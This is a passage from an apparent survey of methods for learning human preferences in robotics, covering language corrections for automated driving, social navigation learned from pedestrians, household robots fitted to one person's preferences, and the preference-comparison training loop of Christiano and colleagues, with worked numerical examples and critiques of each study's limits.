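| "Stay away from the cones" | Cones only | 0.8, confident | +0.74 | +0.003 |

The car learns from the steering alone to tolerate driving off-centre, which she did not want. The vague remark hardly changes that, but the specific one makes the car keep further from cones and leaves its lane-keeping almost unchanged.

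Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 driving simulations in four scenes, in which a simulated person made remarks of varying vagueness. They measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones. With a cone and a puddle in the road, the error was 0.59 using steering alone, 0.30 when the words were used only to select the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. A version that used the language model's proposal but left the steering out of the update did about as well as the full method, although the language model still had information about what the steering had changed.

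The gain was much smaller with real people. In a study with 15 non-expert participants, the error was 0.58 for steering alone, 0.57 for the version without steering in the update and 0.46 for the full method. The full method's error was about a fifth lower than that of steering alone, compared with the reduction of over 70% claimed in the paper's abstract for the simulations. The difference is probably due to how people talk. The simulated person's remarks referred fairly directly to the car's features, but participants said things like "move to the right lane", which do not correspond to any single feature. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. In such cases the method could rely on whichever signal was clearer, which explains why combining them helped.

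Participants found the full method significantly more understandable than steering alone (3.83 against 2.03 out of 7) and more collaborative, and they preferred it overall. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. Recording and transcribing the speech and running the language model took roughly three to six seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 40 to 80 metres in that time, so a remark about one set of cones would often take effect only at the next set.

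The researchers showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to teach. The study therefore tests how well people can convey a known goal, not whether passengers can discover and express their own wishes this way. The researchers also fixed the features in advance, so the misspecification problem would arise if a passenger disliked something outside the list.

### Driving models with a personal style

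Some newer driving systems have no list of features. Instead, they use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that produces driving actions directly from camera images and text. Such a model normally learns from one expert's driving, so it drives the same way for everyone. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted one to individual drivers in *Drive My Way*.

Researchers recorded 30 people driving through 20 scenarios in a simulator, including overtaking, merging and braking for pedestrians. The drivers also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. The researchers then trained two networks together. One turns a driver's questionnaire into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with a recorded stretch of driving. Training makes the two lists more similar if they belong to the same driver and less similar if they don't.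 After training, the questionnaire alone is enough to place a new driver among the known styles.

The driving model receives this list of numbers as an extra input. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for actions that resemble what the driver did in the same situation. The program also feeds the model the numbers of a very different driver and adjusts the target actions to match, so that it learns to drive differently for different people. To keep the basic driving competent, the model learns only small changes to the speed and steering in its original plan.

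A passenger can also ask for a temporary change, for example by saying "I'm in a rush". The reward then combines safety, efficiency and comfort, and a large language model suggests how much each should count. Human experts check these suggestions before training. On a standard set of simulated routes, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 6.2 under conservative ones. Its driving also changed more clearly with the instructions than that of a version with fixed reward weights. Its overall driving score was about 4% lower under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones.

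To test the personal styles, the researchers trained the model on 25 drivers and held out five. They reported results for two drivers from each group, with ten evaluators rating how similar the model's driving was to each driver's recordings on a scale from 1 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for a rival method that adjusts the balance between speed and comfort for each driver. Ratings for the two held-out drivers were almost as high as for the other two, so the questionnaire apparently provides useful information about style, though two people are a very small sample.

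The evaluators judged whether the model drove like the person in the recordings, not whether they would want to ride with it. Wang and colleagues also did not ask the drivers to choose between their copy and a calmer or bolder version. The training reward has the same limitation, because it rewards the model for driving as the person did, which may not be how she wants the car to drive. In the studies by Basu, Haselberger and Schrum and their colleagues, a substantial share of people preferred a driving style other than their own. A copy that scored 10 out of 10 for similarity could still follow the car ahead too closely for its owner's comfort.

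## Learning to move through crowds from pedestrians

An automated car can rely on lanes, traffic lights and right-of-way rules, but a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has to work out from conventions that people rarely write down how close it may pass and when to give way. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, point out that these conventions also vary with the country, the place and the kind of robot. Social navigation is the study of how robots can follow them.

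A cautious robot could predict where each person will walk and stay clear of all those paths, but once a crowd is complex enough, its planner rejects every way forward and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. People get through the same crowd because they make room for each other.

One remedy is to avoid places where the robot could get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths to find these places and steers the robot around them. But a corridor may leave no room to go around, and then the robot has to count on people to move a little.

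Suppose a robot and a woman are walking straight towards each other. The robot steps aside by a metres and she steps aside by b metres, so they pass with a gap of a + b. Let the cost of passing have a weight of 4 on effort and 1 on closeness:

cost = 4(a² + b²) + 1/(a + b)²

If the robot predicts that she will walk straight on, b is 0 and it does best to step aside by 0.71 m, at a cost of 4. If the corridor gives it only 0.5 m to step aside, and they need a gap of 0.6 m to avoid touching, the robot finds no way past and stops. If it instead plans both their movements, the lowest-cost plan is for each to step aside by 0.42 m. They pass 0.84 m apart at a cost of 2.8, and the plan fits the corridor.

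### One model for everyone in the encounter

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning*, learned such a joint model from recordings of people. Ziebart and others had already applied inverse reinforcement learning to pedestrians in 2009, but according to Kretzschmar and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind did not model how several people's paths affect one another. Many also divided space into a grid, which becomes impractical when speed and acceleration matter.

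The researchers used two sets of recordings. For the first, they tracked four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 metres. They had the four read and memorise newspaper articles at numbered places to take their minds off walking. At a signal, all four walked to the next article, so they often had to avoid each other. This gave 81 recorded encounters. The second set, collected by other researchers, covered 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and contained 71 encounters of three to five people.

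The model describes each encounter with five features: walking time, squared speed, squared acceleration, closeness to other people and closeness to walls or obstacles. Closeness is one divided by the squared distance, so it rises steeply at short range. The model sums each feature over everyone in the encounter.

The model then assigns a probability to each set of trajectories for all the walkers, using the maximum-entropy formula from the first section with costs in place of rewards. Since closeness depends on both people's positions, a step aside by one changes which steps are likely for the other. The robot counts itself as a walker. It computes the most likely set of trajectories, follows its own, and treats the rest as a prediction of what people will do. If it predicted people's paths first and then reacted, its reaction would change what they do and make the prediction wrong.

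This approach assumes that people cooperate so that everyone can reach their destination comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail in an evacuation, where people put themselves first. A later joint model, presented in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024), uses game-theory solvers to compute trajectories from the learned rewards.

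### Passing on the left or the right

Two people who meet can pass on either side, but their paths can't be gradually adjusted from one side to the other without a collision. The model by Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore first chooses a passing pattern, which fixes the side on which each pair of people pass each other and each person passes each obstacle. It then chooses exact trajectories within that pattern.

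The patterns have their own features and weights. One feature records which side people pass on, measured by how the line between them rotates. Another counts how often someone walks through a group that belongs together. A third is the cost of the best trajectories within the pattern, so the model can account for people breaking a habit when another pattern is more convenient.

Suppose the recorded walkers pass on the right four times out of five when both sides are equally easy, so the odds are 4 to 1. If a parked trolley adds 1 to the cost of passing on the right, and the weight on cost is 1, the odds fall by a factor of e (about 2.7). The probability of passing on the right drops from 80% to about 60%. If the trolley adds 2 instead, the probability drops to about 35%.

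The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles. The program therefore considers only the few shortest routes for each person, and compares passing on the left with passing on the right only for pairs who would come close to each other.

### Fitting the weights

The program fits the weights by matching average features, as in the taxi study. Computing the averages the model predicts is the hard part here, because several people's positions and speeds over time can combine in too many ways to list.

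Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples drawn with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the cost to move towards likely trajectories. A single sampler would rarely get from one passing pattern to another, because the trajectories in between involve collisions and are very improbable. The program therefore runs a separate sampler for each pattern.

*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, an earlier version of the work by Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, used only the best trajectories in each pattern. People walk less efficiently than that, so the method underestimated the feature values and gave too much probability to patterns that people rarely choose.

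### How people judged the motions

Kretzschmar and colleagues trained the model on four fifths of the encounters and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every encounter had been used for testing. The model predicted people's positions more accurately than the earlier version and two standard simulation methods. All the methods were given each person's final position, which a robot in a corridor would have to guess.

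Ten people also watched 40 animations each and judged whether the movements were human or computer-generated. A quarter of the animations showed recorded human movements, and three methods generated the rest.

| Source of the movement | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Real people | 79% |
| Joint model with sampling | 68% |
| Earlier version | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The social forces method simulates walkers as particles attracted to their goals and repelled by other people. Judges found the joint model significantly more convincing than both alternatives. However, they decided only whether the movements looked human, not whether they would feel comfortable meeting a robot that moved that way.

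The model also controlled a robotic wheelchair that updated its plan five times a second. In one run, the wheelchair expected an oncoming pedestrian to pass an obstacle on one side. When the pedestrian insisted on the other side, the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way.

### From small groups to crowds and images

The joint model was trained on groups of up to five people. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it does not scale to a few dozen. They instead learn a reward for a single robot from three sets of overhead recordings, which contain 365, 341 and 443 pedestrians. Their method needs only people's positions over time and hand-designed features that describe collision risk.

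During training, a simulated robot replaces one recorded pedestrian while the others follow their recorded paths. These people can't make room for the robot, even though the joint model was designed to capture that behaviour.

Deep inverse reinforcement learning replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, trained one on a large public set of pedestrian trajectories. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also replaced most of the hand-made description of the scene with an image of the room from above. The network's other inputs are the past paths of the robot and a person, the person's speed and direction, and the robot's goal. It outputs a reward for each cell of a grid covering six by six metres.

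Training used only 15 demonstrations. To learn more from them, the program added paths from six nearby starting points for each demonstration and penalised abrupt differences in reward between neighbouring cells. The researchers tested the robot in a simulated doorway with one person who never backed off. In ten of the 13 test scenes, a standard collision-avoidance method got stuck face to face with the person.

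The learned robot succeeded in about 92% of runs. Without the smoothing penalty, it succeeded in about 82%, similar to a hand-written rule that made the robot retreat after getting stuck. The learned robot waited to one side before it and the person could block each other, whereas the retreat rule delayed the person by about 20 seconds. But the 15 demonstrations covered a single doorway and a single person, so they don't show how much data a busy station would need. The robot would also need a view of the scene from above.

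### Measuring social quality

Researchers usually score social navigation with hand-made metrics, such as the number of collisions or the time a robot spends too close to someone. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a metric called SN26 on people's ratings instead. They collected 4,427 robot trajectories (182 real and 4,245 simulated) and created more by removing walls from some scenes.

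Raters watched each trajectory from above, read a description of the robot's task, and used a slider to score the trajectory from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). The researchers excluded 15 of the 49 raters for not answering all the control questions, along with others who contradicted themselves on repeated questions or whose scores were too far from the group's average. This left 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories.

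SN26 is a neural network that processes a trajectory step by step. A language model first converts the task description into ten numbers, such as how urgent the task is and how far the robot should stay from people. On trajectories not seen in training, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best hand-made metric, the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot, had a weaker correlation of −0.42, as trajectories with more people nearby tended to get lower scores.

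The closest distance to a person had a correlation of almost zero when calculated from values, but 0.40 when calculated from rankings. Distance probably matters a great deal at close range and hardly at all farther away.

Nearly all the hand-made metrics are among SN26's inputs, so the comparison favours it. The comparison shows that no single hand-made metric is enough, but not how much better the network is than a simple weighted combination of them. SN26 covers only robots travelling to a goal in small indoor spaces, and it predicts the opinions of people who watched from above and were never in the robot's way.

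### Ratings from people in the room

For *Bi3*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who had just shared a room with a robot. They recruited 74 people, 34 at the University of Michigan and 40 at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse. Participants worked in pairs, carrying blocks across a 3.5 by 3.5 metre area to build towers while a robot kept crossing their paths. Each pair did the task with five robot controllers, which used the same planner but predicted people's movements differently.

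After each trial, participants rated the robot on a nine-point scale. Scores are available for all 40 people in France but only 17 in the US, where participants could choose not to share theirs.

| How the robot predicted people | Discomfort, US | Discomfort, France | Competence, US | Competence, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not detect them | 2.79 | 3.12 | 5.07 | 4.84 |
| Treated them as standing still | 2.73 | 2.42 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
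| Assumed constant speed and direction | 2.87 | 2.35 | 4.89 | 5.27 |
| Planned its own path and theirs together | 2.95 | 3.20 | 4.76 | 4.48 |
| Neural network trained on pedestrians | 3.00 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 5.36 |

The neural network had the best average scores in France and the worst in the US. The order in the US could be due to chance, since discomfort varied by at most 0.27 points between controllers and there were only 17 people. The differences in France were larger.

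The French site used a 227 kg robot and the American site a 24.5 kg one, so Stratton and colleagues can't say whether the robot or the culture caused the differences between the sites.

The controller based on joint planning, the idea behind the 2016 model, did badly at both sites, and people complained that it was unresponsive or came too close. But the researchers had removed its ability to back off so that it matched the other controllers, and it updated its plan only eight times a second, compared with 50 for the simplest ones. The result is therefore weak evidence against joint planning in general.

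The last three controllers in the table scored similarly on standard measures such as distance to people and acceleration, but people's impressions of them differed considerably. This is another reason to ask people rather than rely on hand-made metrics alone.

### Do norms carry over between places?

Comparing the American and French sites can't separate the effect of culture from that of the robot, but at least one convention does vary between countries. Marpally and colleagues note that people tend to keep to the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and to the left in Singapore, Japan and India. A robot that always moves to the right would therefore seem polite in Pittsburgh but rude in Tokyo. Marpally and colleagues also cite a large study which found that the distance people prefer to keep from others varies with country, age and gender.

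The joint model has a separate feature for the side on which people pass, so a designer could use local recordings to reverse that feature's weight without changing the others. A neural network trained on images has no single weight for passing side, so its designer would have to retrain it on local examples.

The ACME dataset is meant to supply those examples. Teams at eight sites in five countries recorded 29 hours of human-controlled robots and made 43.5 hours of overhead recordings of pedestrians. Marpally and colleagues report that prediction models trained on narrow data generalise poorly to other places.

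Culture and robot type are partly confounded in this dataset too, because the sites used different robots. The closest match is between one site in the United States and two in Japan, which all used suitcase-shaped robots. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum, so the recordings may reflect how students and museum visitors walk more than how people across a whole country do.

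### Reaching the goal and being acceptable

Recent systems use foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to a task. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a vision-language model, which interprets the scene, with a second network that generates the robot's path. Its training data included 2 million trajectories reconstructed from internet videos, 1.7 million from simulation and 340,000 from real robots, as well as 1.2 million examples in which people had marked where walking is acceptable, such as pavements and crossings. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the system mainly for staying clear of forbidden areas.

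In the real-world trials, a four-legged robot made 20 attempts each at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall. It reached its goal in 51 of the 60 attempts, compared with 37 for the best competing method, CityWalker. The researchers report only success rates for the real robot, not how people around it reacted.

They measured social compliance in simulation as the share of distance or time the robot spent on permitted ground. By distance, the system scored 82.5% and CityWalker 36.1%. Failed runs count as zero, so part of this gap exists because the system reached the goal more often. Dividing each score by its success rate (86.1% for the system, 47.8% for CityWalker) gives the share for successful runs alone, about 96% for the system and 76% for CityWalker.

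A run could count as successful with up to two collisions, so a robot could stay on the pavement, bump into two people and still get a perfect compliance score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their reward uses hand-written rules and should cover more human conventions than where to walk.

### Should a robot walk like a person?

Learning from pedestrians assumes that people want a robot to move as a person would. As with driving, people may want a machine to behave differently from how they behave themselves. The recordings used for the 2016 model contained no robots, so they can't show how people walk around one.

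Marpally and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a robot's abilities from its appearance, so people have reason to behave differently around different robots. To measure the effect, researchers would need to observe the same people doing the same task beside a robot and beside another person. Stratton and colleagues ran no trials with a person in the robot's place. They limited their robots to 0.3 metres per second, roughly a quarter of normal walking speed, so the robots could not have moved like people.

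The joint model also gives the robot's time and effort the same weight as each pedestrian's, because its features add up everyone's. A designer could give the robot's effort less weight. In the corridor example, if the robot's effort counted a quarter as much as the woman's and there was enough room, the robot would step aside by 0.85 m and the woman by only 0.21 m. Recordings that include only people can't be used to determine how much the robot's effort should count.

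Robots often learn norms from people who will not have to live with the results. The hotel recordings show how guests walked, but not whether they would accept a robot that moved the same way. SN26 did ask people for their opinions, but its filter treated those who disagreed strongly with the majority as unreliable. The filter could therefore exclude someone who wants robots to stay much farther away than most people want, perhaps because she is unsteady on her feet.

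Kretzschmar and colleagues recognise that copying pedestrians isn't always desirable, and their method can also learn from a person who steers the robot by remote control. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020), the robot learned from the people it passed, who pushed on its force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to go past them. This method records what people want from a robot, but in a busy corridor the robot would still have to reconcile people's conflicting wishes.

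## Fitting household robots to one person's preferences

Unlike a robot in a busy corridor, which has to suit whoever walks past, a household robot serves the same few people every day, so it can learn how each of them likes things done. It can't rely only on what most people want, since one person may keep shirts in a drawer and another on a shelf. But each person has limited patience for teaching it.

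### Learning where things go

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built TidyBot, a mobile robot arm that picks objects up off the floor and puts them away. It learns where they belong from a few examples. Someone might say that a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. A large language model summarizes these examples as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet.

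The program then gives the categories from the rule, here light and dark clothing, to CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The robot drives to an object and takes a close-up, CLIP picks the category that best matches the picture, and the rule gives the destination. The language model also decides from examples whether the robot should place or toss each kind of object.

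Wu and colleagues tested the rules on a text benchmark of 96 scenarios, in which the language model saw where a person had put some objects and had to place others. It chose the right place for 91.2% of the new objects. It did less well when asked to place them directly from the examples, without first writing a rule. In eight real scenarios, the robot put away 85.0% of the objects. That figure also counts failures to find, recognise or grasp an object, so it doesn't measure the rules alone.

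A rule drawn from a few examples can fit them all and still be wrong. Suppose someone keeps a white T-shirt and white socks in the drawer and a black jumper in the closet. "Light colours go in the drawer" fits all three examples, but so does "thin clothes go in the drawer", and the two rules put a white jumper in different places. If the language model chooses the colour rule, CLIP will only classify garments as light or dark, and the robot will not check how thick they are.

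One more example, such as a black T-shirt, would show which of the two rules is right, but the person doesn't know that the robot can't tell them apart. A robot could look for such an object itself and ask about it, much as comparison-based methods choose their questions.

### Improving the robot's path a little at a time

TidyBot's examples show where an object goes but not how the arm should carry it there. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, taught robots this second kind of preference. The robot proposes the trajectory that scores best under its current weights, and the user makes it slightly better. She can choose a better trajectory from a ranked list, move one point of the path on a screen, or move the arm itself by hand. The robot then changes its weights:

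θ′ = θ + Φ(improved) − Φ(proposed)

This is the rule for learning from pushes with the learning rate set to 1, except that the robot sees the improved path instead of inferring it from a brief force. The features describe the objects and people near the path, so the right motion can depend on what the robot is carrying.

Jain and colleagues proved an upper bound on the robot's average regret, which is how far its trajectories score below the best one under the user's true reward. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many improvements cut it in half. The user never has to show the best trajectory, as long as her improvements close some fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best trajectory on average. If the proposal scores 4, the best trajectory 10 and her version 5.5, she has closed a quarter of the gap. The bound is looser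 when the fraction is smaller, and looser still when her improvements fall short of that fraction.

The regret falls at the same rate as for methods that require optimal demonstrations, although the constant depends on how helpful the user is. The guarantee also assumes that the features can represent the user's preferences.

Jain and colleagues tried the method on household chores with a PR2 robot and on a grocery checkout with a Baxter. Users could train the robots in a few minutes by making only a few improvements to their motions. A checkout is a good test of preferences that depend on context, because a knife and a carton of eggs need different care on the same route.

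### Telling the robot what to change

Adjusting a robot's path usually changes several features at once, but a comment can address just one. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people watched one trajectory and responded with a phrase such as "move farther from the stove".

The robot first has to learn what such phrases mean for its motion. The researchers collected pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. The sentence might be "move faster" even if nobody would want the faster version. One neural network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns a sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training adjusts both models so that ψ points in the same direction as the change in φ from the first trajectory to the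 second.

When a user makes a remark, the program adds ψ to the φ of the trajectory she saw. The result stands for an imagined trajectory that is like the first one but farther from the stove. The program then trains a reward model on two kinds of comparison:

- The imagined trajectory is better than the one she saw.
- The imagined trajectory is better than those that other remarks would have produced, since she could have made any of them and chose this one.

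A simplified example shows what the second kind adds. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of speed and distance from the stove, and each remark raises one of the two by 1. The robot is unsure whether the user's weights on speed and distance are 2 and 1, or 1 and 2. The user says "move farther from the stove".

| Comparison | Probability if speed matters more (2, 1) | Probability if distance matters more (1, 2) |
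|---|---|---|
| Farther is better than no change | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Farther is better than faster | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The first comparison hardly separates the two theories, because she values distance under both. The second raises the odds of the distance theory over the other by a factor of 2.7. But this relies on people mentioning the change that would help most, and someone might mention the stove just because it is easy to describe.

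In simulation, the reward model learned faster from remarks than from comparisons, and training on both kinds of inferred comparison worked better than using either alone. Hirota and colleagues then tested the method on a real arm that had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove while avoiding a pan. Ten people taught it with 20 typed remarks and, separately, with 20 choices between two trajectories. Half started with the remarks. After every five remarks or choices, participants rated the trajectory that the reward model then scored highest.

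Ratings over the whole session were higher with remarks (p < 0.05), and final survey scores were 23.9% higher on average. Answering also took 11.3% less time per question, even with typing, because people had only one trajectory to watch. Nine of the ten people were satisfied with how time-efficient remarks were, compared with one for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while only six found remarks convenient.

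A further study with ten people tested whether the robot should choose which trajectory to show next. It picked the one it expected to get the most informative answer. Survey scores were 8.31% higher than with random choice, but the improvement in the trajectory ratings was not significant. The robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20 of them, so the random version would have shown many of the same ones.

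Preparing the robot took much more data than teaching it. The researchers generated 321 trajectories and 496 sentences from three features they had designed: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The robot can only interpret remarks about objects that appeared in this training, and each remark has to concern one feature. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of ordinary speech that their method can't yet handle.

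### Learning from the other cook

People who share a task with a robot also reveal their preferences through their own work. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a pizza-making task in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot fetches the ingredients and the person assembles them. Both know the toppings, but the robot doesn't know what order the person wants to add them in or how many containers she will tolerate on the shared table.

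The user can press one button to approve what the robot has just done and another to reject it. The robot also learns from her own actions. The method assumes that one set of weights describes how she wants both partners to work, so if she adds cheese while the sauce is also within reach, the robot infers that it should fetch cheese first next time.

Candon and colleagues treat every signal as a noisily rational choice. Suppose the robot could have fetched any of five ingredients. Pressing the approval button identifies one of the five as the best, while a rejection only means that one of the other four would have been better, so rejections are weak evidence on their own. When the person adds an ingredient herself, her choice identifies one option as clearly as an approval does, and she doesn't have to stop working to give this feedback.

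In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the learned weights was 0.15 when the robot used both button presses and the person's actions. The error was significantly higher with buttons alone (0.25) or actions alone (0.24). The simulated people pressed a button after every robot action and never pressed the wrong one. They chose their own actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them. The robot's error rose when it assumed the wrong level of rationality for those actions.

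The user study had 21 participants, 16 of them students. Each made a practice pizza following a simple preference, then chose a preference from a set the researchers offered and made three more pizzas with a robot arm. The researchers fitted the rationality coefficients to each person's practice pizza and ran the rest of the learning afterwards from recordings.

| Signal | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the preference |
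|---|---|---|
| Buttons alone | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's own actions alone | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

Candon and colleagues found that the type of signal had no statistically significant effect on the error (p = 0.07), and they did not compare the three conditions directly with one another. Buttons alone did worse than the overall average. Combining buttons with the person's own actions gave the lowest error, but the actions alone gave slightly fewer conflicts. These results support learning from people's actions more than they support adding buttons.

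The errors were also several times larger than in simulation, though the simulated robots learned from ten pizzas instead of three. The learning came later, so the participants never worked with a robot that had adapted to them, and the study can't show whether they would have noticed the difference.

### One reward for everyone, one each, or a few

All these methods learn from one person at a time. A manufacturer could instead train a single reward model on everyone's answers. Each customer would then have to answer only a few questions, but people with unusual preferences would get a robot that suits the majority. Training a separate reward model for each person avoids this, but one person's answers may be too few and too noisy. The manufacturer would also have to check a different policy for every customer.

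In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose training a few reward models, each for a group of people with similar preferences. Users label short clips of robot motion as good or bad. The program first learns a general description of the motions from everyone's clips, ignoring the labels so that mistaken ones can't distort it. It then assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains their labels, retrains each model mainly on its own group's labels, and repeats both steps eight times. Labels from outside the group count for 5% as much, which keeps a very small group's model from fitting its few labels too closely.

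Assigning a person to one of a few groups takes much less information than learning their reward from scratch. If one group's model gives each of a person's labels a probability of 0.8 and another's gives 0.5, five labels make the first group about ten times as likely (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5).

Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 scripted teachers, programs that judged clips of four simulated walking or running bodies on three features, such as stability and energy use. Each teacher labelled 50 or 100 clips. Policies trained for three or five groups of teachers satisfied them better on average than a single shared policy or individual ones, and also did better for the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

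The best choice depended on how many labels each teacher gave. On one of the bodies, groups did much better on average than either alternative with 10 to 50 labels per teacher, while individual reward models had the highest average with 500. At ten seconds to watch and judge a clip, 50 labels take about eight minutes and 500 take about 83 minutes. A single shared reward did surprisingly well for the least satisfied teachers when labels were scarce, but its results fell sharply as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500.

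The experiments included no real people and no household tasks. The scripted teachers all judged by the same three features and differed only in how much weight they gave each one, while real users may care about different things altogether. TidyBot instead gets general knowledge from a language model trained on text from many people, and learns what is particular to one household from a few examples.

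### Testing robot policies on personal preferences

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which could in principle follow a preference stated in their instructions. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this ability in simulated household scenes. It pairs a task, such as putting a mug on the table, with one of 37 preferences. Eight concern motion, such as moving slowly or keeping away from the stove. Fourteen concern technique, such as picking up an object by its handle. The other 15 are user profiles, such as a liking for red objects or sweet drinks, that affect which object or place the robot should choose.

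The benchmark scores task success separately from preference satisfaction. Each run gets a satisfaction grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot completes the task. Six existing models received the preferences as text, without special training.

| Model | Task success, no preference | Satisfaction, motion | Satisfaction, technique | Satisfaction, user profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
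| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2% | 7.3% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3% | 20.7% | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| π0-fast | 86.9% | 27.6% | 18.3% | 17.7% |
| UniVLA | 80.8% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 60.0% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

The best model, π0.5, completed every task that came with a technique preference, but its satisfaction score was only 25%. This is the score it would get if every run earned the second-lowest grade, not the share of preferences it followed. With user profiles, its success rate also fell, to 19.1%, because the profile determines which object is correct.

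Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on demonstrations that followed the preferences. Satisfaction reached 82.5% on the tasks and room layouts used in training, but fell to 28.4% in new layouts with the same tasks and preferences. With the same number of demonstrations, the model learned better when they covered more layouts.

The model also had trouble when a preference was only implied. For example, one prompt mentions that the mug has just come out of the microwave instead of asking the robot to use the handle. On prompts that included preferences in the task description, some only by implication, preference satisfaction was 42.6%. It rose to 70.1% when the training data also included ordinary tasks without preferences, but success on tasks with motion preferences then dropped from 90.0% to 66.9%. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3%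 of runs, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%.

This is far more training data than one owner could provide. The benchmark contains more than 100 demonstrations per task on average, nearly all generated by a program, while TidyBot needs a few sentences. TidyBot needs so little because it turns the preference into an explicit destination before the arm moves, so the arm's controller never has to interpret the preference. That works for where to put a shirt, but a preference about how to move has to affect the motion itself.

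LIBERO-PeRM also gives the robot each preference in words, so it tests whether a robot can act on a preference but not whether it can learn one from a person's habits, corrections or answers. Fifteen people who reviewed the benchmark rated its preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility, but nobody has yet lived with a robot that follows them.

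## Training robot control policies from human comparisons

Demonstrations and corrections need someone who can produce a better motion. Nobody can guide a one-legged robot through a backflip by hand, but most people can watch two attempts and tell which came closer. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses these judgements to train a reward model that scores motions, then trains a policy by trial and error to earn high scores.

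Researchers had already tried training policies from human comparisons on small problems, with rewards made of hand-designed features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the features with neural networks and trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Later robot methods build on their training loop, and language model developers adopted the same idea.

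### The 2017 loop

The robot starts with a random policy. A program records how it moves and picks out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, a person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. A reward model learns to score each moment of motion so that its scores fit all the answers so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as possible. The robot then moves differently, which gives the person new clips to compare. These steps run in parallel, so the robot never waits for an answer.

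To fit the reward model, the program adds up the predicted reward over each clip and puts the two totals into the noisily rational formula from the first section. This gives a probability P for each possible answer. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1)]

The sum is over all pairs of clips. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1, and for a tie both are ½. If the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.4 for clip 2, the model gives clip 1 a 69% chance of being chosen. If she chose clip 1, the pair adds 0.37 to the loss, and if she chose clip 2, it adds 1.17. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards for clip 2 and lowers those for clip 1.

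The person compares whole clips, so her answer doesn't show which moment she liked. The model can learn this only from many clips that share some moments and differ in others. Only the difference between the two clips' total scores matters, so the program can shift all the scores to average zero.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to allow for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. Without this change, one wrong answer about two clips whose predicted total rewards differ by 10 would add 10 to the loss and could distort the whole model.

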